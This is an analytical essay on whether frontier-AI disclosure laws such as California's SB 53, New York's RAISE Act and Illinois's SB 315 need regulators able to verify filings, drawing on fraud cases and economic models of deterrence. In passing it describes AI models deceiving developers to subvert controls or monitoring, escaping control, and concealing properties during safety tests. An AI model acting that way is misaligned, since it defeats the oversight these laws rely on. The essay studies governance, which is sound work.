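# Whether mandatory disclosure duties need regulators able to verify them

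## Disclosure duties for frontier AI developers and the question they raise

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers of artificial intelligence to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. Internal use means anything the company itself does with a model, such as writing software or running experiments, whether or not customers ever get it. The duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

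The office receives these summaries through a secure web portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that leads to the portal, lists them alongside reports on safety incidents. SB 53 requires the office to review the incident reports that developers send, but not the summaries. The act also gives the office no power to obtain the assessment behind a summary, interview the people who carried it out or test the model. Only staff with a specific need to know may read a summary, and California's public records law does not apply to it, so outsiders cannot check it either. A developer may also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule that it specifies. If a summary understated a danger, the state would have no routine way of noticing and would depend on someone coming forward, such as an employee whom the act protects from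 retaliation.

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish specified information about oneself or file it with a public body. Such duties are common. Taxpayers report their incomes, factories report their emissions, and candidates report their donors. A filing is any report made under a disclosure duty, whether it is published or sent to a regulator in confidence. The law can penalize people who file late or not at all. It can also penalize people whose filings are materially untrue or misleading, which is called false-statement liability. A regulator can often identify a late filing from its own records, but to prove that a filing is false, it also has to know the facts that the filing misreports.

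A safety standard differs from a disclosure duty because it limits what a firm may do, whatever the firm reports. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was close to a safety standard, but Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before they began training a model. The first version of New York's law banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer could have broken either rule while describing its model accurately, which is all a pure disclosure duty requires, even if the model is alarming.

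A licence requires a firm to get the state's permission before it starts, and an official can refuse. The New York and Illinois acts resemble licensing, but neither lets officials reject a developer's filing on the ground that they think a model is dangerous. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its assessed share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. The specific penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessment.

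One requirement in these laws is partly a disclosure duty and partly a standard. Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer writes the framework and can choose to commit to very little.

### What the laws require

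SB 53 covers any frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, later fine-tuning included. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

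- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of internal use. The act sets no minimum for any of the ten. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need to report only basics, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers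 must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card, the long technical report that developers already tend to publish with a model, satisfies the duty if it contains the same information.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law gives the state no corresponding right to read it.

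The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These cover unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty to report such deception applies even if nobody is hurt, and the deception may leave no trace outside the developer's own systems.

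New York's governor signed the state's law on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced a threshold based on computing with California's revenue test, and it cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 almost word for word over long stretches and no longer bans models with unreasonable risk.

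Illinois came third, in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions and adds a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this addition as a move from transparency to verification.

The European Union's AI Act places documentation duties on all providers of general-purpose models and further duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice that details these duties. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other means, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its strictest part, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), covers only models with systemic risk. The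 chapter was meant for about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement by its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500m revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
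| What they publish | Framework; transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of framework and model reports where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| What they file in confidence | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incident reports | Same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to any other schedule | Under the Code, framework and model reports; incident reports |
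| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent risk | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
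| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; also the Attorney General for incidents | The Commission's AI Office |

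As of October 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. The three state laws differ mostly in small ways, though a few of the differences affect verification. New York's office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements. New York and Illinois both charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, while California's SB 53 does not. Illinois calls for machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". The differences between the states and the EU are larger. Since August, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

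### False statements and good faith

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about its management of catastrophic risk. It also bars a large frontier developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

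The exception in SB 53 covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so it would not protect a company that sincerely believed a careless claim or one that knew a plausible claim was false. The law does not specify which side has the burden of proof. New York and Illinois copied the bans and the exception. The EU's rule is narrower. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request.

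A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exception among the final changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of internal-use assessments from public view. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk therefore breaks the act but faces no civil penalty under it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

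An Attorney General who sued would have to show what the developer's tests had found and what its staff knew when they wrote the statement, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files.

### Three senses of "effective"

People who call a disclosure duty effective may mean only that filings arrive. An official can tell when a scheduled filing is missing. A missing incident report is harder to detect because the duty begins only when an incident occurs, and an official who receives no report can't tell whether there were no incidents or the developer kept quiet about one. California's quarterly summaries present some of the same difficulty. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that made none has nothing to summarise.

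They may instead mean that filings are accurate, so that what a filing states is true and what it leaves out does not mislead. An inaccurate filing does not always create liability, because a developer that tested its model carefully and still missed a danger will file an inaccurate summary in good faith and break no law.

Or they may mean that conduct improves: developers test more, guard their model weights better, or hold back a model they would otherwise have released. Accurate filings will not improve conduct if nobody with influence over the developer reads them. Conduct can also improve whether or not a filing is accurate, for instance when preparing it makes managers look at a risk they had ignored. It could also get worse if a developer did fewer assessments in order to have less to report, although its own framework may commit it to some assessments.

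California's legislators drew part of this distinction in the findings that open SB 53. They called for mandatory reporting to provide "timely and accurate information", and added that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care". The discussion below treats whether filings arrive, whether they are accurate and how developers behave as separate questions, because it is easy to mistake a full set of filings for an accurate one, or to take accurate filings as proof that the industry is safer.

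Verification means comparing a filing with evidence that the filer does not control, and it bears most directly on the filing's accuracy. It probably matters more for some facts and filers than for others. Anyone can confirm a model's release date, but the result of an internal test may exist only on the developer's servers. Some filers would gain a great deal from a false filing and others nothing, and some have employees, rivals or investors who would expose one. Tax offices, environmental agencies and election commissions have dealt with these differences for decades. Their experience can help to show for which facts and which filers the accuracy of a filing depends on a regulator's power to verify it, which is a narrower question than whether disclosure works.

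## What it means for a regulator to be able to verify a filing

To verify a filing, a regulator needs a legal right to see the evidence, staff with the skill to understand it, enough people and money to review the filings it receives, and some evidence outside the filer's control. Together these make up its verification capacity, and a regulator that lacks just one of them can fail badly.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the right to examine Bernard Madoff, who ran a $65 billion Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. After complaints, it conducted three examinations and two investigations of his firm, according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. But it lacked skill. It often sent "an inexperienced examination team", according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple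 Failures on Madoff*, and many examiners accepted Madoff's story that he timed the market by "gut feel". Independent evidence was also available. The Depository Trust Company keeps central records of securities holdings and transfers, and Madoff expected the SEC to call it and expose him. The ABA Journal reported that the SEC never did, although the call would have shown that he was trading far less than his customers' statements claimed. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that ties to Madoff or his family had influenced the examiners, so incompetence is a better explanation for the failure than corruption.

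In Germany, the problem was partly legal access to information. The payments company Wirecard announced in June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. FREP examined company accounts first, and the financial regulator BaFin could then take over. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) rated both bodies' staff as highly skilled and their resources as adequate, but concluded that they may have lacked the power to demand the information they needed, from auditors and others, to substantiate a suspicion of crime. Better powers might not have been enough, because FREP also missed warnings in the international press and did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination. Germany has since given BaFin all of this supervision and widened its investigative powers,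 according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

American food labels show that a regulator can know how to verify a filing and still lack the money to do it. Anyone can buy a packet and measure its vitamins, and the two main agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture, employ plenty of scientists who know how. In 1994 the FDA took random samples and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both agencies nevertheless gave up random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of label claims.

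Sometimes a regulator can't verify a filing because it lacks independent evidence. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay the developer reports. Even an agency with unlimited access to the model and many engineers would have to get those facts from the developer, its suppliers or the people concerned.

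### Kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the filing arrived? | A list of who must file, and when | Late and missing filings | Everything about the contents; the absence of a report on an event the checker never heard of |
| Is it complete? | The legal list of required contents, ideally as a standard form | Skipped items | Facts left out of an item that looks full |
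| Is it consistent with itself and with earlier filings? | An archive, and someone who can read filings side by side | Wrong sums, contradictions, unexplained jumps | A false story that the filer keeps up |
| Does it match a second record? | A record of the same fact from someone independent, and the right to obtain it | A fact that the filer reported differently from the other party | Facts that nobody else recorded; collusion |
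| Do the underlying records support it? | A right to inspect, and specialists to do it | Claims with no basis; results that grew milder on the way into the filing | Forged, destroyed or withheld records |
| Does a fresh measurement agree? | Access to the thing itself, with instruments and skill | Errors and fraud in the original measurement | Changes since then; anything the instrument cannot measure; whether the filer lied or blundered |

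A regulator verifies a filing, in the strict sense, when it compares the filing with a second record. Checks for arrival, completeness and consistency compare it only with a legal list or the filer's own words, and a careful liar will pass all of them. These checks take little effort, though, and regulators do act on them. California's privacy agency, for example, has brought actions against data brokers only for failing to register and pay a fee.

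Completeness is harder to check than the table suggests. The PCAOB, the US board that sets rules for auditors of listed companies, distinguishes in *AS 1105* between two claims that every company makes in its accounts. "Existence" means that the assets in the accounts are real, and "completeness" means that everything that belongs in the accounts is there. An auditor can test existence by picking an entry and looking for the asset. To test completeness, she has to start outside the accounts, with suppliers' invoices for instance, and check whether each one is recorded. A regulator that has only the filing cannot test completeness, even if the filer has ticked every box.

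A regulator can at least use a consistency check to decide where to look. Madoff's returns were unusually steady and, according to one warning, showed "no correlation to the overall equity markets in over 10 years". This proved nothing by itself, but it was a good reason to contact the Depository Trust Company.

The order of the middle rows is loose. The PCAOB standard treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and the SEC would have learned more from one query to the DTC than from weeks with Madoff's books. According to a tip, he kept two sets. Inspecting records ranks higher here only because it reaches more facts, since most of what a firm does isn't recorded in anyone else's files.

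How much an inspection proves also depends on the inspector's method. Under the same standard, asking the company's staff is never sufficient on its own. Watching them work is better, but they may work differently when observed. The inspector can also repeat the company's procedure herself. The standard calls this reperformance, and it comes close to a fresh measurement.

### Truth, adequacy and kept promises

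A regulator may want to know whether a statement is true, whether the practice it describes is good enough, or whether the filer did what it had promised. Each question needs different evidence, and a regulator can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Some of the SEC's work on Madoff, as Cooley relates, examined whether disclosures to his hedge-fund investors were adequate, but the agency never established whether the trades had taken place.

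*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true, and treats assessing a company's practices against a standard as a separate task. One of its sample audit conclusions illustrates the difference. The auditor reports having reproduced a company's internal tests of a model's capabilities and confirmed that the company followed its "release gate", the conditions it had set for releasing the model. These findings support the company's test results and show that it kept its commitment, but they do not establish whether it ran the right tests or set strict enough conditions.

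Judging whether safeguards are adequate requires a standard, and SB 53 does not supply one. A state official might find every sentence of a frontier AI framework accurate, think the safeguards weak, and still have no basis in the act for objecting.

A regulator can check whether a developer kept a promise only if the promise is precise and there is a record of what happened afterwards. A promise to run a named test before every release is specific enough to check, unlike a promise to test "as appropriate". If a developer breaks a promise but states that it kept it, it has also made a false statement.

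### Who does the checking, and when

The regulator can rely on auditors for some of this capacity, as Illinois plans to do from 2028. California's legislature took a more tentative step in September 2026 when it passed SB 813, which lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" that show expertise and independence. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note that no developer has to hire one, and that AI companies now largely decide who evaluates them, with what access, and what is made public. Relying on auditors helps a regulator only if it can obtain what they know. Wirecard had an auditor throughout, but BaFin and FREP may not have had the power to get the information they needed from that auditor.

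The capacity to verify a filing can also be spread among the public. Competitors, customers, employees and reporters each know something that a regulator doesn't, and the regulator spends nothing on them until one of them complains. American law lets a food company sue a rival over deceptive claims, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice. Most outsiders can check a filing only if it is public.

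FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts because its system of sampling and rotation had selected them, and the accounts for the first half of 2018 because BaFin asked it to, on grounds of risk. A routine check like the first reaches filers whom nobody suspects, and any deterrent effect comes from this, but the examiner may not know where to look. ESMA thought the examination of the 2014 accounts should have paid more attention to matters central to Wirecard's business, such as the money its customers owed it.

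An investigator who arrives after an allegation or a disaster knows much better where to look, and the harm is evidence that the filer can't edit. But findings about one suspicious filer can't be generalized to the rest. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors cannot project results from items they chose for looking odd onto the whole set. The FDA could estimate how often vitamins were misstated because it had sampled at random. For filings about catastrophic risk, an investigation prompted by harm starts after the event that the duty was supposed to help prevent.

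### One sentence, checked at every level

Suppose a large developer releases a model and writes in its transparency report, "We tested the model for help with biological weapons and found no significant uplift." Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other tools, such as a search engine.

To check that a developer has filed its report, an official needs to know that the developer is covered by the law and has released a new model. The official can usually learn both from newspapers.

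To check completeness, she can compare the sentence with the contents that SB 53 requires. The sentence describes an assessment and its result but omits the role of outside evaluators, so she can write back and ask. But she cannot tell whether the developer ran four other tests and left out the one that went badly.

To check whether a filing is consistent, a regulator needs an archive of past reports and some knowledge of the field. If the developer's last report described a weaker model as close to its danger threshold, a finding of "no significant uplift" in a stronger one calls for an explanation. The regulator would also look up what the developer's framework means by "significant". It may give a number, but if it doesn't define the word, the developer can decide what it means after seeing the results.

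A second record might exist if the developer used outsiders. A laboratory that supervised the volunteers, or a firm that wrote the questions, could confirm directly to the official that a test took place, when, and with how many people. That would support the claim "we tested", but it would support "found no significant uplift" only if the outsider had also scored the results or run its own test. If the developer did everything in-house, the official may have no outsider to ask.

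She could get much further with the underlying records. She would want the test plan, the questions, the model's answers, the scores, the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on or off, and drafts of the report, in case an earlier one said "some uplift". She would need the power to compel the developer to hand these over, a secure place to read dangerous material, and a biologist to help her. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks that power, so it could check the filing only against whatever second record somebody volunteered.

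The records can also show that a true statement rests on an inadequate test. A developer that put twenty textbook questions to its model and got poor answers could honestly publish the sentence. The biologist would say that the test was too easy on the model to show much. If the developer had promised a trial with human volunteers in its framework, it would also have broken that promise, even though the sentence would still be true.

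A fresh measurement means testing the model again. The checker needs the version that the developer tested, preferably also one with the safeguards removed, and a way to confirm that the tested version matches the one customers are using. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that reproduces a sample of a company's own tests, among other work, would take several months and cost around $1 million or more, but they stress that the estimate is very uncertain. A cheaper audit that lasts from a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's word might cost $300,000 to $600,000.

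If the new test also finds nothing, the sentence looks better supported but is not proved. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a model that conceals a property during a test produces the same results as a model without it. If the new test finds substantial uplift, the developer was probably wrong. The checker has to go back to the records to find out whether the developer was also dishonest.

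## Why a filer would tell the truth: detection, penalties and provable claims

No regulator can retest every model or reopen every set of accounts, so the accuracy of most filings depends on what filers expect to happen if they lie. Economists have modelled this since the 1960s, and their models, though simple, help show when a small chance of detection is enough to keep a filer honest and when even certain detection would fail to.

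### The basic condition

Suppose a filer could gain an amount g by misreporting. This is the difference between its position after a false report and its position after a true one, so it includes trouble avoided, such as a delayed release, as well as money earned. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the false filing and proves it. Let F be the fine, and S everything else the filer loses if caught, such as damages, customers and reputation. A filer that cares only about its average gain or loss reports truthfully when

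p(F + S) ≥ g

The left side is the average cost of a lie and the right side is what the lie brings in.

The reasoning goes back to Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968). Becker thought that a useful theory of crime could apply the analysis economists use for other choices, without special theories of psychological inadequacy or inherited traits. In his account, the public decides how severely to punish the people it convicts and how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender.

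Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by describing a worrying test result as reassuring, perhaps because candour would delay a release. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the fine were its only loss, the developer would lie even if it were certain to be caught, since it would still be $9 million better off. If it would also lose $200 million in business and lawsuits, a detection probability of about 5 per cent would be enough to deter it. The table varies the fine and the other losses, with the gain, g, fixed at $10 million. All the amounts are invented except the fines of $1 million and $10 million, which are legal maximums.

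| Fine (F) | Other losses (S) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1m, the maximum in SB 53 | $0 | Even 100% is too low |
| $1m | $10m, because the developer forfeits its gain when caught | 91% |
| $1m | $50m | 20% |
| $1m | $200m | 5% |
| $0 | $200m | 5% |
| $10m, the maximum before the final changes to SB 53 | $0 | 100% |
| $600m, or 3% of a turnover of $20bn, as EU law allows | $0 | 1.7% |

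If S is $200 million, abolishing SB 53's fine barely changes the result, because the developer already has so much else to lose. The ban on false statements could still matter to it if a suit by the Attorney General alerted customers to the lie or helped investors bring their own claims. If a developer's customers don't care about catastrophic risk, the fine is the law's main deterrent, and it is too small to discourage lying for a gain of this size.

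The filer may also face F and S with different probabilities. To collect the fine, the Attorney General has to prove the lie and answer any claim of good faith, but a customer can leave after reading a newspaper article. S is therefore often the more likely loss, but it is harder to predict. It also shrinks when a company expects to fail unless it releases its model soon, because that company has little left to lose by lying.

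The gain from lying also differs between facts in the same filing. Few developers would profit from a false release date, so almost any chance of detection is enough to deter one. The same company might report nine items honestly and lie about the tenth because telling the truth would mean losing a product.

### Why most taxpayers don't cheat

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this kind of reasoning to income tax in 1972. They treated hidden income as a risky investment, which pays off if the tax office never finds it. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, restates the model. Each hidden dollar saves the taxpayer tax at a rate t. If the tax office finds it, the taxpayer pays a higher penalty rate, θ, instead. He does best to hide at least some income when

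t > pθ

This is the earlier condition reversed and applied to a single dollar, with t as the gain from hiding it and θ as the total loss on detection. The taxpayer's dislike of risk affects how much he hides but not whether he hides anything, because hiding the first dollar is a very small gamble. A developer that must call its model either safe or unsafe can't lie by a small amount, so if it dislikes risk, it may tell the truth even when lying would leave it slightly better off on average.

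Under the model, if the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, a taxpayer will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 50%. Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10%. Critics objected that nearly everyone would then evade tax, which they found implausible.

Sandmo replies that taxpayers act on the chance of detection they perceive, which some data suggest they overestimate. He adds that in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who understates her wages is almost certain to be caught, however few audits there are. The 1972 paper allowed for the stigma of being found out, and Sandmo later added a bad conscience, which troubles the evader even if nobody finds out. Conscience works like an extra tax on cheating, so people will lie only for a larger gain.

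The point about employers seems the most useful for designing a disclosure duty, and we can test it against measurements of misreporting by type of income. Where a second record exists, a computer can compare every filing with it, so the audit rate is a poor guide to p. Where there is no second record, the regulator has to rely more on audits, tips, conscience and filers' fear of being caught. It can probably sustain that fear by publicising the cases it brings. An agency that has never checked a filing gives filers little reason to overestimate p.

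### A lower price for owning up

Some duties require a filer to report that something has gone wrong. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a model in which the state catches only some of the people who cause harm. Those who report themselves pay a smaller penalty for certain, while those who keep quiet risk a larger one.

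Suppose a company has caused a harmful accident, the state has a 20 per cent chance of finding out by itself, and the fine would then be $1 million. Staying silent costs the company $200,000 on average. If the state fines a company that comes forward $190,000, reporting is cheaper. This hardly weakens deterrence, because the average cost of causing an accident falls by only $10,000. A much lower fine for reporting would weaken deterrence more by making accidents cheap.

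Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The state saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a definite penalty instead of the risk of one.

Leniency reduces the chance of detection a regulator needs, but some chance is still necessary. If p is zero, a company that considers only its own costs has no reason to report, even under a complete amnesty. Reporting also usually takes staff time and invites awkward questions. If this costs the company $50,000 and the fine for staying silent is $1 million, p has to be at least 5 per cent even under a complete amnesty.

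The American AI acts already resemble this model. They penalise a developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, but not for the incident itself unless it involves a breach, such as the developer's failure to follow its own framework. That exception could discourage reporting, because an honest report might reveal the breach. Detection is probably the bigger difficulty. If a model deceives its developer without hurting anybody, the chance of detection, p, may be close to zero, and a developer that considered only fines and the cost of reporting would not report the incident.

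### When silence gives a firm away

In some markets, firms might disclose bad news even without the threat of a fine, because customers would assume the worst about a firm that stayed silent. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) sets out this argument and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same one.

Imagine three firms whose models score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety scale. Each firm knows its score and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the three scores but not which firm has which, and they pay more for a safer model. If all three firms stay silent, customers expect the average, 60, from each. The firm with 90 does better by proving its score. Customers then expect an average of 45 from the two silent firms, so the firm with 60 proves its score too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the firm with 30, and customers can work out its score whether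 or not it discloses it.

In Milgrom's own version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can reveal or conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he can't misreport. Vagueness doesn't help him, because if he says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a sceptical buyer concludes that it only just meets it. Milgrom proves that if the buyer always responds in her own interest to what she hears, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to her purchase.

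If the result applied to frontier AI, a disclosure duty would be much less necessary. But it requires the buyer to be able to verify both the salesman's data and his statement that he has reported everything he knows. The statement is harder to check, as it is for the auditor looking for missing invoices. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. In one equilibrium of that game, the salesman reports his most favourable results and the buyer assumes that the others were no better than the worst one reported. A reader who knows that a developer ran twenty safety tests and published five can make the same assumption about the other fifteen. She can't do this if she doesn't know how many tests it ran, and Milgrom doesn't address that case.

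Unravelling also fails if the seller may not have the facts. In an example from Hummel, Morgan and Stocken's *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a test of a product's quality is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but stays silent about a bad one, and the buyer can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all models score 90 and half score 30, and that half of the tests are inconclusive. A silent developer may have found a 30, or its test may have been inconclusive, in which case its model's expected score is 60. The second case is twice as common, so a reader who reasons correctly expects a silent developer's model to score 50. A developer with a bad result therefore gains 20 points by keeping quiet.

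Readers may not reason that well. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses.

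The experiment may exaggerate how credulous investors are, because someone who reads company reports for a living gets more feedback than a newcomer to a laboratory game. Readers of reports on catastrophic risk get very little feedback, because the disasters that would correct their guesses are rare. A legal list of required contents could help these readers, because it doesn't depend on them noticing what is missing.

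### Claims that nobody can prove

If none of the three firms can prove its score, the firms with 30 and 60 can both claim 90, and the firm that really has 90 can't stand out. Customers learn to ignore all three claims and expect 60 from every firm, as they did before any firm made a claim.

Economists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey some information when the speaker and listener share some interests, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

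Their standard example can be applied to a developer and a regulator. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants precautions that match the danger. The developer wants them 10 points lower because precautions are expensive, though it doesn't want an accident either. For both, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the precautions they get and the ones they want. The regulator can't believe an exact figure, because if it did, a developer whose model scored 60 would say 50. The developer can credibly report only whether the danger is "low", meaning below 70, or "high". The regulator sets precautions at 35, the middle of the range, after "low" and at 85 after "high". A developer at exactly 70 wants 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the two reports. At any other score, the developer does better by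 reporting the true range.

So the regulator gets only one honest word from a developer that knows an exact number. If the developer wanted precautions at least 25 points lower than the regulator did, the regulator would not get even that, and it would be sensible to ignore whatever the developer said.

A penalty for false statements gives a filer a reason to tell the truth only if p, the chance of detection, is above zero. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws may prevent sellers from misreporting. But a buyer must be able to judge the demonstration, and somebody must be able to detect a breach of the law. Unravelling therefore can't replace verification, because it starts from claims that somebody can verify.

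Verifying only some developers could still put pressure on the rest. If a developer with a safe model could hire a credible outsider to confirm its results, customers might grow suspicious of developers that hired nobody. California's SB 813, which lets developers choose whether to use a designated verifier, could work this way. However, Jin and colleagues' findings suggest that customers might be slow to become suspicious.

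### Auditing a few filings

A regulator that has to pay to verify filings must decide which ones are worth checking. Robert Townsend studied a version of this problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). A borrower knows how much his project earned, but his lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If the lender has to decide in advance which reports will always lead to an audit, she does best with something like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed amount, and the lender audits him only if he claims that he can't repay it. She doesn't need to audit a borrower who repays in full, because he has no reason to exaggerate his profits.

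A regulator can apply the same principle by spending its audit money on the kind of report a liar would send. A report of "no significant uplift" is usually a better candidate for an audit than one of "high risk", although a developer raising money may have reasons to exaggerate its model's power.

Townsend also pointed out that random audits could do better. Deterrence depends on the chance of an audit, so the lender doesn't need to check every suspicious report. Suppose a regulator receives 100 filings and a thorough audit costs $1 million, roughly the figure Brundage and colleagues gave for one that reproduces some of a company's tests. Auditing every filing would cost $100 million. If a filer gains $10 million from lying but loses $201 million if caught, five random audits, costing $5 million, are just about enough to deter lying. This assumes that an audit always uncovers a lie. If audits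 uncover only half of lies, the regulator needs ten.

Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could have fewer filings to audit. If ten developers filed every quarter, they would send 40 summaries a year, and two audits would cover one in twenty. California couldn't carry out even those two audits under SB 53, because the act gives the state no right to see the assessments behind the summaries.

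More audits can't make up for penalties that are too low. In the first row of the table, a regulator that audited every filing and caught every lie would still deter nobody, because a developer would pay the $1 million fine and keep the rest of its gain. An audit could still deter lying there if it came before the developer collected its gain. If an auditor has to confirm a test result before release, a false result she catches doesn't make the release any earlier, so g falls to roughly zero and the size of the fine matters much less.

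Random audits also require a regulator that keeps auditing even when it finds no lies. If audits deter every lie, they will find only honest filings, and a legislature looking for savings may decide they waste money. Once filers learn that the audits have stopped, they again have a reason to lie. American food regulators stopped random sampling even though it had found many errors.

### What a report is worth to its reader

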